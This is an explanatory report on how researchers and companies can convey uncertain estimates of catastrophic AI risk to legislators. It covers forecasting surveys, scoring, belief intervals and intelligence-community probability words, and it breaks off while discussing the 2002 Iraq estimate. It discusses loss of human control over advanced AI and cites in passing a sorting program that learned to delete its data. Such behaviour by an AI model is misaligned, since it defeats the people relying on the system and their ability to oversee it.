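# Communicating Uncertainty About Catastrophic AI Risk to Lawmakers and Regulators

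## Calibration, deep uncertainty and the settings in which experts report risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes or enables mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control, though individual laws set their own thresholds. Legislators and regulators get most of what they know about it from researchers who warn of it and from companies that build AI systems and vouch for their safety. Both groups have to report a judgement and how unsure they are of it, because they can't measure the risk as an insurer measures the risk of a car crash. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists, pandemic advisers and nuclear engineers have faced the same task for longer, and some of them have adopted fixed methods for it.

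Suppose a committee chair asks a researcher for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The researcher thinks it is somewhere between 1% and 30% and knows of no study that would narrow the range. "Ten percent" falls within that range, but the chair will probably hear it as a measurement, like a failure rate found by testing. "I don't know" is also true, but one member may take it to mean that there is little to worry about, and another that the witness is hiding something. Both answers have caused trouble. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an online panic followed in September 2026 when millions of people came across the odds of 10% or 20% that AI researchers routinely discuss. A month later, the Speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked AI executives to quantify the risk and called it "troubling at best" that Meta's witness had no figure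 to hand, according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*.

### What calibration can check

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. If seven out of ten such forecasts come true, the record fits good calibration, but ten forecasts are too few to establish it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get exactly seven only about 27% of the time, and someone whose "70%" events really happen half the time would still get seven or more in about one in six sets of ten forecasts. Distinguishing the two requires a longer record. Good calibration also doesn't prove much insight. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

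There is no series of outcomes against which to check the calibration of AI catastrophe forecasts. A researcher who gives a 10% probability of catastrophe this century will get one outcome. If no catastrophe happens, that would be compatible with 10%, but also with 1% or 50%, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecast.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that checking forecasters on other questions and trusting those who do well does not solve this problem. A fine record on elections, for example, would not persuade anyone to believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Past experience is an excellent guide to a coin toss and a decent one to car accidents, where they suggest that an estimate might shift by 20% depending on which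 past drivers the insurer counts as similar. It is a weaker guide to wars and treaties, and weaker still to AI catastrophe.

A forecaster can also greatly overstate rare dangers with little effect on their score. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an examiner who wanted a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead would need around a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, or around a trillion under the Brier score, both standard ways of grading forecasts. The numbers are this large partly because the two forecast different events, so chance differences between the events hide a small difference in skill. Scoring both on the same events would cut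 the first figure to something like a hundred thousand, which is still far too many for catastrophes.

This is a strong argument against treating a witness's track record as proof of a figure. It does not show that the figure is wrong or support a witness who says the risk is negligible, since nobody can check that claim against a record either.

Calibration can also depend on how listeners interpret a statement. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2026 paper on how language models put risk into words, cites evidence that expert panels and the public interpret probabilities differently. One definition it reviews counts a statement as calibrated only if people who rely on it can make calibrated predictions of their own. Under that definition, a witness with a sound view can still give miscalibrated testimony if lawmakers misinterpret it.

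### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

A person about to roll a fair die faces chance. The process is well understood, and no amount of study will improve on the one-in-six probability of rolling a six. A person guessing how many coins are in a jar faces ignorance, because the number is already fixed and could be found by counting. Parents choosing the schooling that will best serve a newborn at the age of forty face a third kind of uncertainty. They have no dependable model of how the economy will change, they cannot list the jobs that will exist, and they may disagree about whether income or contentment matters more.

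The parents face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. This matters in a legislature because expertise in computer science cannot settle how much economic growth a country should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster.

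Specialists differ on how deep the uncertainty goes. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* describes a condition in which analysts can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot even make such a list for advanced AI, which puts the problem beyond what economists call Knightian uncertainty, the difficulty of assigning probabilities to known events. The difference matters in testimony because a witness with a roughly complete list can take a committee through it and say what each case would require. Without such a list, any total probability leaves out an unknown amount, and an honest witness has to say so.

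Most questions about AI mix ignorance, chance and deep uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a given model can help a novice make a toxin comes largely from ignorance, which experiments can reduce. Whether one of a million users will try to make one on a given day is closer to chance. Whether people will keep control of systems far more capable than themselves is deeply uncertain. A single percentage for "AI risk" does not separate these three kinds of uncertainty.

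### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is judged to be, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. A commuter whose train has been late three days in ten might put the likelihood of a delay tomorrow at 30%. Confidence in that figure is high if it comes from two years of notes, but low if it comes from a visitor who heard a stranger on the platform say "about a third of the time".

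A visitor and a commuter who give the same probability that a train will be late would act alike tomorrow morning, but three late trains in a row should change the visitor's estimate a good deal and the commuter's hardly at all. Confidence in an estimate also matters when a legislature writes a law. A 10% likelihood held with high confidence can support a permanent rule, while the same 10% held with low confidence is a reason to fund better evidence and set a date for review. If a witness gives only the number, the committee can't tell which of these responses it needs.

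### Testimony and safety submissions

Experts report AI risk to governments mainly in two settings. The first is testimony to a legislature, spoken or written, which is short, adversarial and public. The witness has a few minutes, and the politicians control who appears, in what order and on which questions. At one state hearing on AI, the committee gave the first panel to union representatives because it saw workers as essential partners in shaping the technology (New York State Senate, 2026). Questions may be designed to extract a concession. The NYC Public Advocate (2026) asked company representatives which guardrail they would push back against hardest, implying that lawmakers should aim for that one. Most people will hear only one sentence of an answer, so they will miss a qualification in the next.

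A formal safety submission is long and structured, and its central document is often a safety case. Its readers are specialists who must decide whether to license a plant, clear an aircraft or allow a system into service. They can send the submission back with questions. A bare percentage is of little use to them because they want to see where the number came from.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It starts from a top claim, for example that a model offered to the public with certain filters will not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It then divides that claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, an analysis or a stated assumption.

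Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all safeguards. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the residual risk includes the harm from the hundredth and from kinds of request that nobody thought to test.

A witness has to leave out some assumptions to keep listeners' attention, but an engineer who leaves one out of a regulatory submission may invalidate the whole argument. The same company often has to provide both testimony and a submission, and a regulator who has read the submission can notice when the testimony sounds more certain.

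### Honesty and credibility

We judge each way of expressing doubt here by its honesty and credibility. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes and what the evidence supports, including any dissent or gaps in the evidence. It is credible if listeners continue to trust and use the source, even after the outcome is known.

A witness can remain credible without being honest. In a hypothetical case, the head of safety at an AI company privately puts the chance that a new model will contribute to a mass poisoning at 3%. The tests lasted two weeks, and two colleagues think the figure should be much higher. The head of safety tells a committee, "Our tests found no evidence of danger." The statement is literally true but dishonest, because it leaves out the 3% estimate, the short testing period and the colleagues' dissent. No poisoning follows, and the committee invites the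 same witness back the next year.

Suppose the same witness instead discloses everything. The evening news reports a 3% chance of mass poisoning, and the committee demands to know why the product is on sale. Again nothing happens, and a year later members remember a false alarm and stop listening. The statement was honest but lost credibility, even though a year without a poisoning was almost no evidence about whether the warning was sound, since an event with a 3% chance fails to happen 97 times in 100.

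Credibility in this sense depends on listeners' judgment, so an expert who bluffs and happens to be right can gain it. It also depends on more than the expert's wording. In a September 2026 interview on PBS NewsHour, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar described an accusation by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that companies such as Anthropic make gloomy claims to shape the regulation of their own industry. No wording can remove that suspicion, but a witness who says what evidence would change the estimate gives listeners something they can check regardless of the witness's motives.

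### Acting without a number

Menin's question assumed that a legislature needs a figure. The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He was answering Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a government acting on a probability must be able to explain to the public where it came from. Tokson replies that this principle would rule out many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater, but does not consider that a reason to wait for precise figures.

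For cases like this Tokson recommends maximin: compare the worst outcome under each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. With invented figures for the net benefit to society, the choice might look like this:

| Policy | If AI proves manageable | If AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | +100 | −1,000 |
| Strict rules | +70 | −200 |

A legislator who follows maximin chooses strict rules without needing a probability, because the worst outcome under them is −200 rather than −1,000. A legislator who would rather maximise the average benefit needs only a rough probability, because strict rules have the higher average once the chance of danger exceeds about 3.6%. That legislator most needs a witness to say whether the chance is clearly above such a threshold, clearly below it, or impossible to place.

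*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that maximin runs into serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high risks and costs, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. The table shows the second problem. If the +100 were +10,000, for a technology that might cure most cancers, maximin would still select strict rules because it depends only on the worst outcomes. Tokson acknowledges that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers think that the lost innovation outweighs the harms. The claim that uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation therefore survives Sunstein's objections, but the stronger claim that a precautionary strategy is the best choice for AI now also requires a view about the benefits.

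Tokson also disputes that the risk is beyond estimation. One can split extinction into steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, it fails to share human goals, and it displaces humans, who die out. Each step has partial precedents, such as machines that beat people at chess and Go, a sorting program that learned to delete its data, and the native animals that invasive species have wiped out. Multiplying the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, gives the probability of extinction. Invented values of 50%, 40% and 25% give 5%. But if every value could be half or double the estimate, the result ranges from about 0.6% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the precedents because they think animal extinctions are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

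The two sides disagree less on the main question than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probability estimates to justify policy, and maximin doesn't require them. But it still requires judgement, because Tokson applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". Without that condition, governments would have to prepare for the alien invasions that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. To show that AI meets the condition, Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. His argument therefore still depends on expert probabilities and on how reliable they are.

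A committee can pursue that question without demanding a percentage, by asking questions that a witness facing deep uncertainty can answer truthfully. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, suggests asking advocates of a policy what evidence they rely on, what evidence would change their minds, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before the chance to act has passed.

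## Where estimates of AI catastrophe come from

Every percentage for AI catastrophe that reaches a lawmaker begins as somebody's judgement. Some figures are one person's estimate. For example, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for such a figure. Other figures summarise many people's judgements, which research groups collect through surveys and forecasting tournaments. These carry more authority in a hearing because they seem to represent a whole profession, but they depend a good deal on what the organisers asked and how they summarised the answers.

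### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. By AI Impacts' count, 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Each person also got one of three differently worded questions about extinction.

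| What the researchers put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

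The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 61%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the first row of the table, and one very worried person accounts for most of the difference. A witness could truthfully tell a committee either "the typical researcher says 5%" or "researchers on average say 16%". The median better describes the middle of the field. The mean suits a calculation of expected harm, but a witness who cites it should also tell the committee that a minority with very high answers pulls it up.

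Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. The mean for the narrower question was also three points higher, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question left the median at 5%, either because researchers expected most of the danger within a century or because they paid little attention to the date. Matthew Tokson has stated that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. In the 2023 data, that is true only for the question about control, where 51% gave such an answer.

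Estimated dates were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. Some researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on the question format. Those who saw example odds of rare events gave much lower estimates.

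The response rate is also a problem if worried researchers were more likely to answer. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were three times as likely as their colleagues to reply, the true share among everyone invited would be about 17%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation obscured the topic and that the group paid participants. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, though nobody knows the opinions of those who did not respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, still declined to answer after reading the questions, objecting that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

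### The Persuasion Tournament

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute, which studies methods of prediction, wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, which a survey of first answers cannot show. The 169 participants were 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Because it was impractical to wait until 2100 to pay rewards, the organisers judged long-range forecasts partly by how well participants predicted each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

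The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, although they were offered money for persuading others.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' figure was about eight times higher under this definition, but the two groups remained far apart. *Beyond P(doom) for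 AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports some of the reasons. The concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and a single new fact about AI is unlikely to settle that difference.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and the results on three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given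 what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the scoring does not support raising the superforecasters' low risk estimates. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. This also weakens a suggestion by Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject all these figures but wrote in 2024 that anyone who did use them should prefer the superforecasters'.

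### Newer panels and changing definitions

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists estimated the chance that AI directly causes one, first assuming that AI remains an assistant to human workers in 2030 ("slow" progress), then assuming that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks ("rapid" progress). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates without either assumption, and the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

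| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' answers range from 0.08% to 10%, depending entirely on the date and the assumed speed of progress. Anyone who quotes the 10% should say that it assumes rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress only a 23% chance, though one reader argued that the organisers had misreported the answers to that question.

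The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But a model's good record on ordinary questions is no better evidence that it can forecast catastrophe than a person's would be. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Lowering the threshold for catastrophe changes the estimates far more than any of this. The panel's median estimate was 62% for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. By comparison, a tenth of humanity is about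 800 million people. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) lists "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" first, at 21.5%. The headline, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", wrongly presents that figure as the share of experts who were worried.

A phrase such as "on the current path" can change an estimate as much as a definition can. Some panellists expected early disasters to provoke protective laws before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity, so their forecasts included a government response. If the risk is 10% when governments do nothing and 2% when they act, a forecaster who thinks either equally likely will give an overall figure of 6%. The figure "on the current path", if that means no new laws, is 10%. A legislator deciding whether to act needs both the 10% and the 2%, because the 6% includes a guess about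 what the legislator will do.

Some estimates come from splitting the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as in Tokson's argument. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does this with a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. Multiplying their average answers for six steps gives 18.7%, close to the 23.2% they gave when asked directly. The essay's best estimate from the same answers is 1.6%, because its calculation uses the range of answers for each step instead of the average.

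A smaller invented case shows why the spread of estimates matters. Suppose there are two steps, and for each step half the experts say 90% and half say 1%. The average for each step is 45.5%, and multiplying the averages gives about 21%. The four possible combinations are 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%, so the median is 0.9%. The essay is right that most combinations carry a low risk, but the average across all four is still about 21%, and nearly all of that comes from the 81% combination. For a government weighing expected deaths, that combination matters most, and a witness who reports only the median leaves out the case the government most needs to plan for.

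### Whether lawmakers should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject similar past events and forecasters' track records as a basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. They also consider calculating it from a tested theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate from physics how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress or the behaviour of governments.

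Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at tournament participants' written reasons. They found speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, rather than quantitative models. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a high figure. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their size, and the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress.

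Policymakers can misread even a sound estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, from which policymakers then take only a vague fear.

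Defenders of forecasting reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast that no one can check or compare. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which compares two probabilities without stating either. They answer the general charge of one-sidedness by saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a legislature, but it concerns who should bear the consequences of a mistake and doesn't make their own comparison any more reliable.

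When forecasters give numbers, others can also see how much they change their minds. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators still flatly denied that it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Similarly, two people who put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and 10% can say in advance how much a crippling AI-enabled cyberattack would change their estimates. If the first would go to one in a thousand and the second would hardly move, the committee learns that the second already expected such an attack.

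The Ukraine forecast, though, could be scored within weeks, whereas no one will ever score a forecast of extinction. A committee can hold a witness accountable for such a figure only through the reasons and nearer-term predictions the witness gives with it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and want every forecast to come with an explanation of its method, so the practical disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. A bare percentage meets neither side's standard, but a committee can question one that comes with its definition, date, assumptions and reasons.

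### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn begins with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence guarantees at least a 1/6 chance of a star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person who must give a single probability might note that one of the three visible sides has a star and answer 1/3, which assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who assumed that half the hidden sides had stars would say 5/12.

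Lohn divides an expert's view of AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief equals C, and Plausibility equals C + I. Leaving out ignorance gives a probability of C/(C + N). In the die example, C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6.

Now imagine three witnesses who all tell a committee that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20%.

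| Witness | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Baker | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Chen | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2% | 20% | 92% |

Adams claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance, so more research would not help. Chen has very little evidence in either direction, so a good experiment could change Chen's figure a lot. The interval between Belief and Plausibility shows this difference, which a single percentage hides. Lohn's method also helps locate disagreements. A sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptic had strong evidence against it and the expert had almost none. They would agree on the case for catastrophe, so the committee should ask about the case against it.

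Combining witnesses' estimates is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe. The weight on both being uninformative is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders instead represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.68, and contradict each other with a weight of 0.29. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4.2%.

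The same two opening figures can produce a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but two AI experts have usually read the same papers. Lohn admits that the variety of methods is an important shortcoming, and it is a good reason to show a committee each witness's interval separately.

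The interval doesn't show where the truth lies between its ends, or which end should guide a decision. A legislator who waits for strong evidence will look at Chen's 2% and do nothing, while one who wants to rule out disaster will look at the 92% and act. Plausibility is also high for any danger that nobody has studied, so a legislature could not use it alone to decide which threats to tackle first. The inputs are still subjective, and Lohn warns that experts may be worse at giving them than at giving probabilities, which they have practiced more.

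Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These two questions would improve most hearings, even if nobody did the arithmetic.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

All these methods assume that people can say what they are estimating, but *Dark Speculation* argues that no one can list the possible disasters from advanced AI. A regulator worried that a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. AI analysts often have no such description of the harm, and they tend to imagine the future only in terms of past disasters.

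This is a serious objection to adding up a list of scenarios, but a weaker one to a question that specifies only the outcome. A panellist can estimate the chance that AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity without naming every route to it, just as an actuary can estimate next year's deaths without listing each accident. But the panellist has no equivalent of the actuary's records of past deaths from all causes, and has to guess how much danger comes from routes nobody has described. In Lohn's terms, that guess belongs under ignorance. An expert who counts the failure of every known scenario as evidence of safety will make N too large and Plausibility too low.

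*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers receive the summary. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the federal terrorism insurance programme described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta and required insurers to estimate their losses. Repeating the process identifies dangers that nobody had imagined, and separating the teams prevents the people who invent a vivid story from also deciding how likely it is. The underwriters would still have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, so for likelihood they would depend on the same kind of judgement as the panels. They could estimate losses with more confidence, because a detailed scenario specifies which people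 and buildings would be affected.

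## Fixed probability words in defence intelligence

A witness with an honest estimate of AI risk still needs listeners to understand it as intended. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Their main approach is a short list of words, each with a defined numerical range. American analysts, for example, use "likely" to mean a chance of 55% to 80%, a definition any reader can look up.

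### A serious possibility

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 at one end to 80 to 20 at the other.

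Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to assign numerical odds to probability phrases. They started with 11 phrases but abandoned that list because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points.

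Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for important events whose odds no one could state. Analysts were to use the word without a modifier, as a signal to make contingency plans. A witness testifying about AI could use it in the same way to report deep uncertainty about whether people will lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. The witness would have to use it rarely, since Kent warned that many trivial "possibles" would dull the reader's attention. Officials also resisted hearing that something could not be estimated, and asked analysts what they were paid for. Julie Menin reacted similarly when Meta's witness had no figure to hand.

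Kent never got an agreed vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression, and that many readers would miss a precise meaning anyway. A survey by David Wark, which the CIA published in the same year as Kent's essay, was a little more encouraging. Analysts most often took "probably" to mean 75%, and policy staff 70%. The gap was wider for "highly likely", which analysts most often took to mean 90% and policy staff 80%.

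### The American and British scales

American intelligence agencies now have a common list of probability words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the directive. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" that Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The current version appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

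| American range | American words (two permitted sets) | British range | British words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance / remote | above 0% to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely / highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely / improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds | about 40% to under 50% | realistic possibility |
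| 55–80% | likely / probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely / highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain / nearly certain | about 95% to under 100% | almost certain |

Neighbouring bands on the American scale share an edge, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale leaves gaps of about five points between bands and has no word for 22%. Analysts have to decide which side of the gap the evidence favours. This avoids arguments over borderline cases, but an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to misreport it slightly. The two countries also use some of the same words for different odds. "Unlikely" covers a 40% chance in Washington but not in London, where 40% is a "realistic possibility". An AI company testifying in both capitals would need to know this.

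Both lists work poorly for very low probabilities, which matter most for catastrophic risk. On the British scale, the Persuasion Tournament's medians for extinction from AI, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, are both a "remote chance", which hides an eightfold disagreement. The American scale has no word for 0.38%, and its term for 3%, "almost no chance", is correct by the table but sounds like advice to stop worrying. Kent had noticed the same problem at 30%, which is a highly significant chance of something important but sounds negligible when called "improbable". His remedy was to add a few words of explanation.

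A band can also include probabilities that call for different decisions. In the earlier example of light and strict AI rules, strict rules had the better average result once the chance of danger passed about 3.6%. A legislator who hears a witness say "remote", which means 1–5%, can't tell whether the witness's estimate is above or below 3.6%.

Directive 203 requires analysts to do more than choose a word from the list. They must also explain what makes them unsure, state the assumptions a judgement depends on, and tell the reader about significant disagreements between agencies. Most of these rules respond to mistakes the agencies made in 2002.

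### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with Congress about to debate war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. These estimates are the most authoritative documents that American intelligence agencies write together. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), they typically took three to six months, but officials began this one by 12 September and approved it on 1 October, without sending it to outside experts.

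The classified text stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". It added that Iraq, "if left unchecked", would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. It also contained serious doubts, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces. The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. Three bodies dissented:

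- The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. It thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were most likely for artillery rockets.
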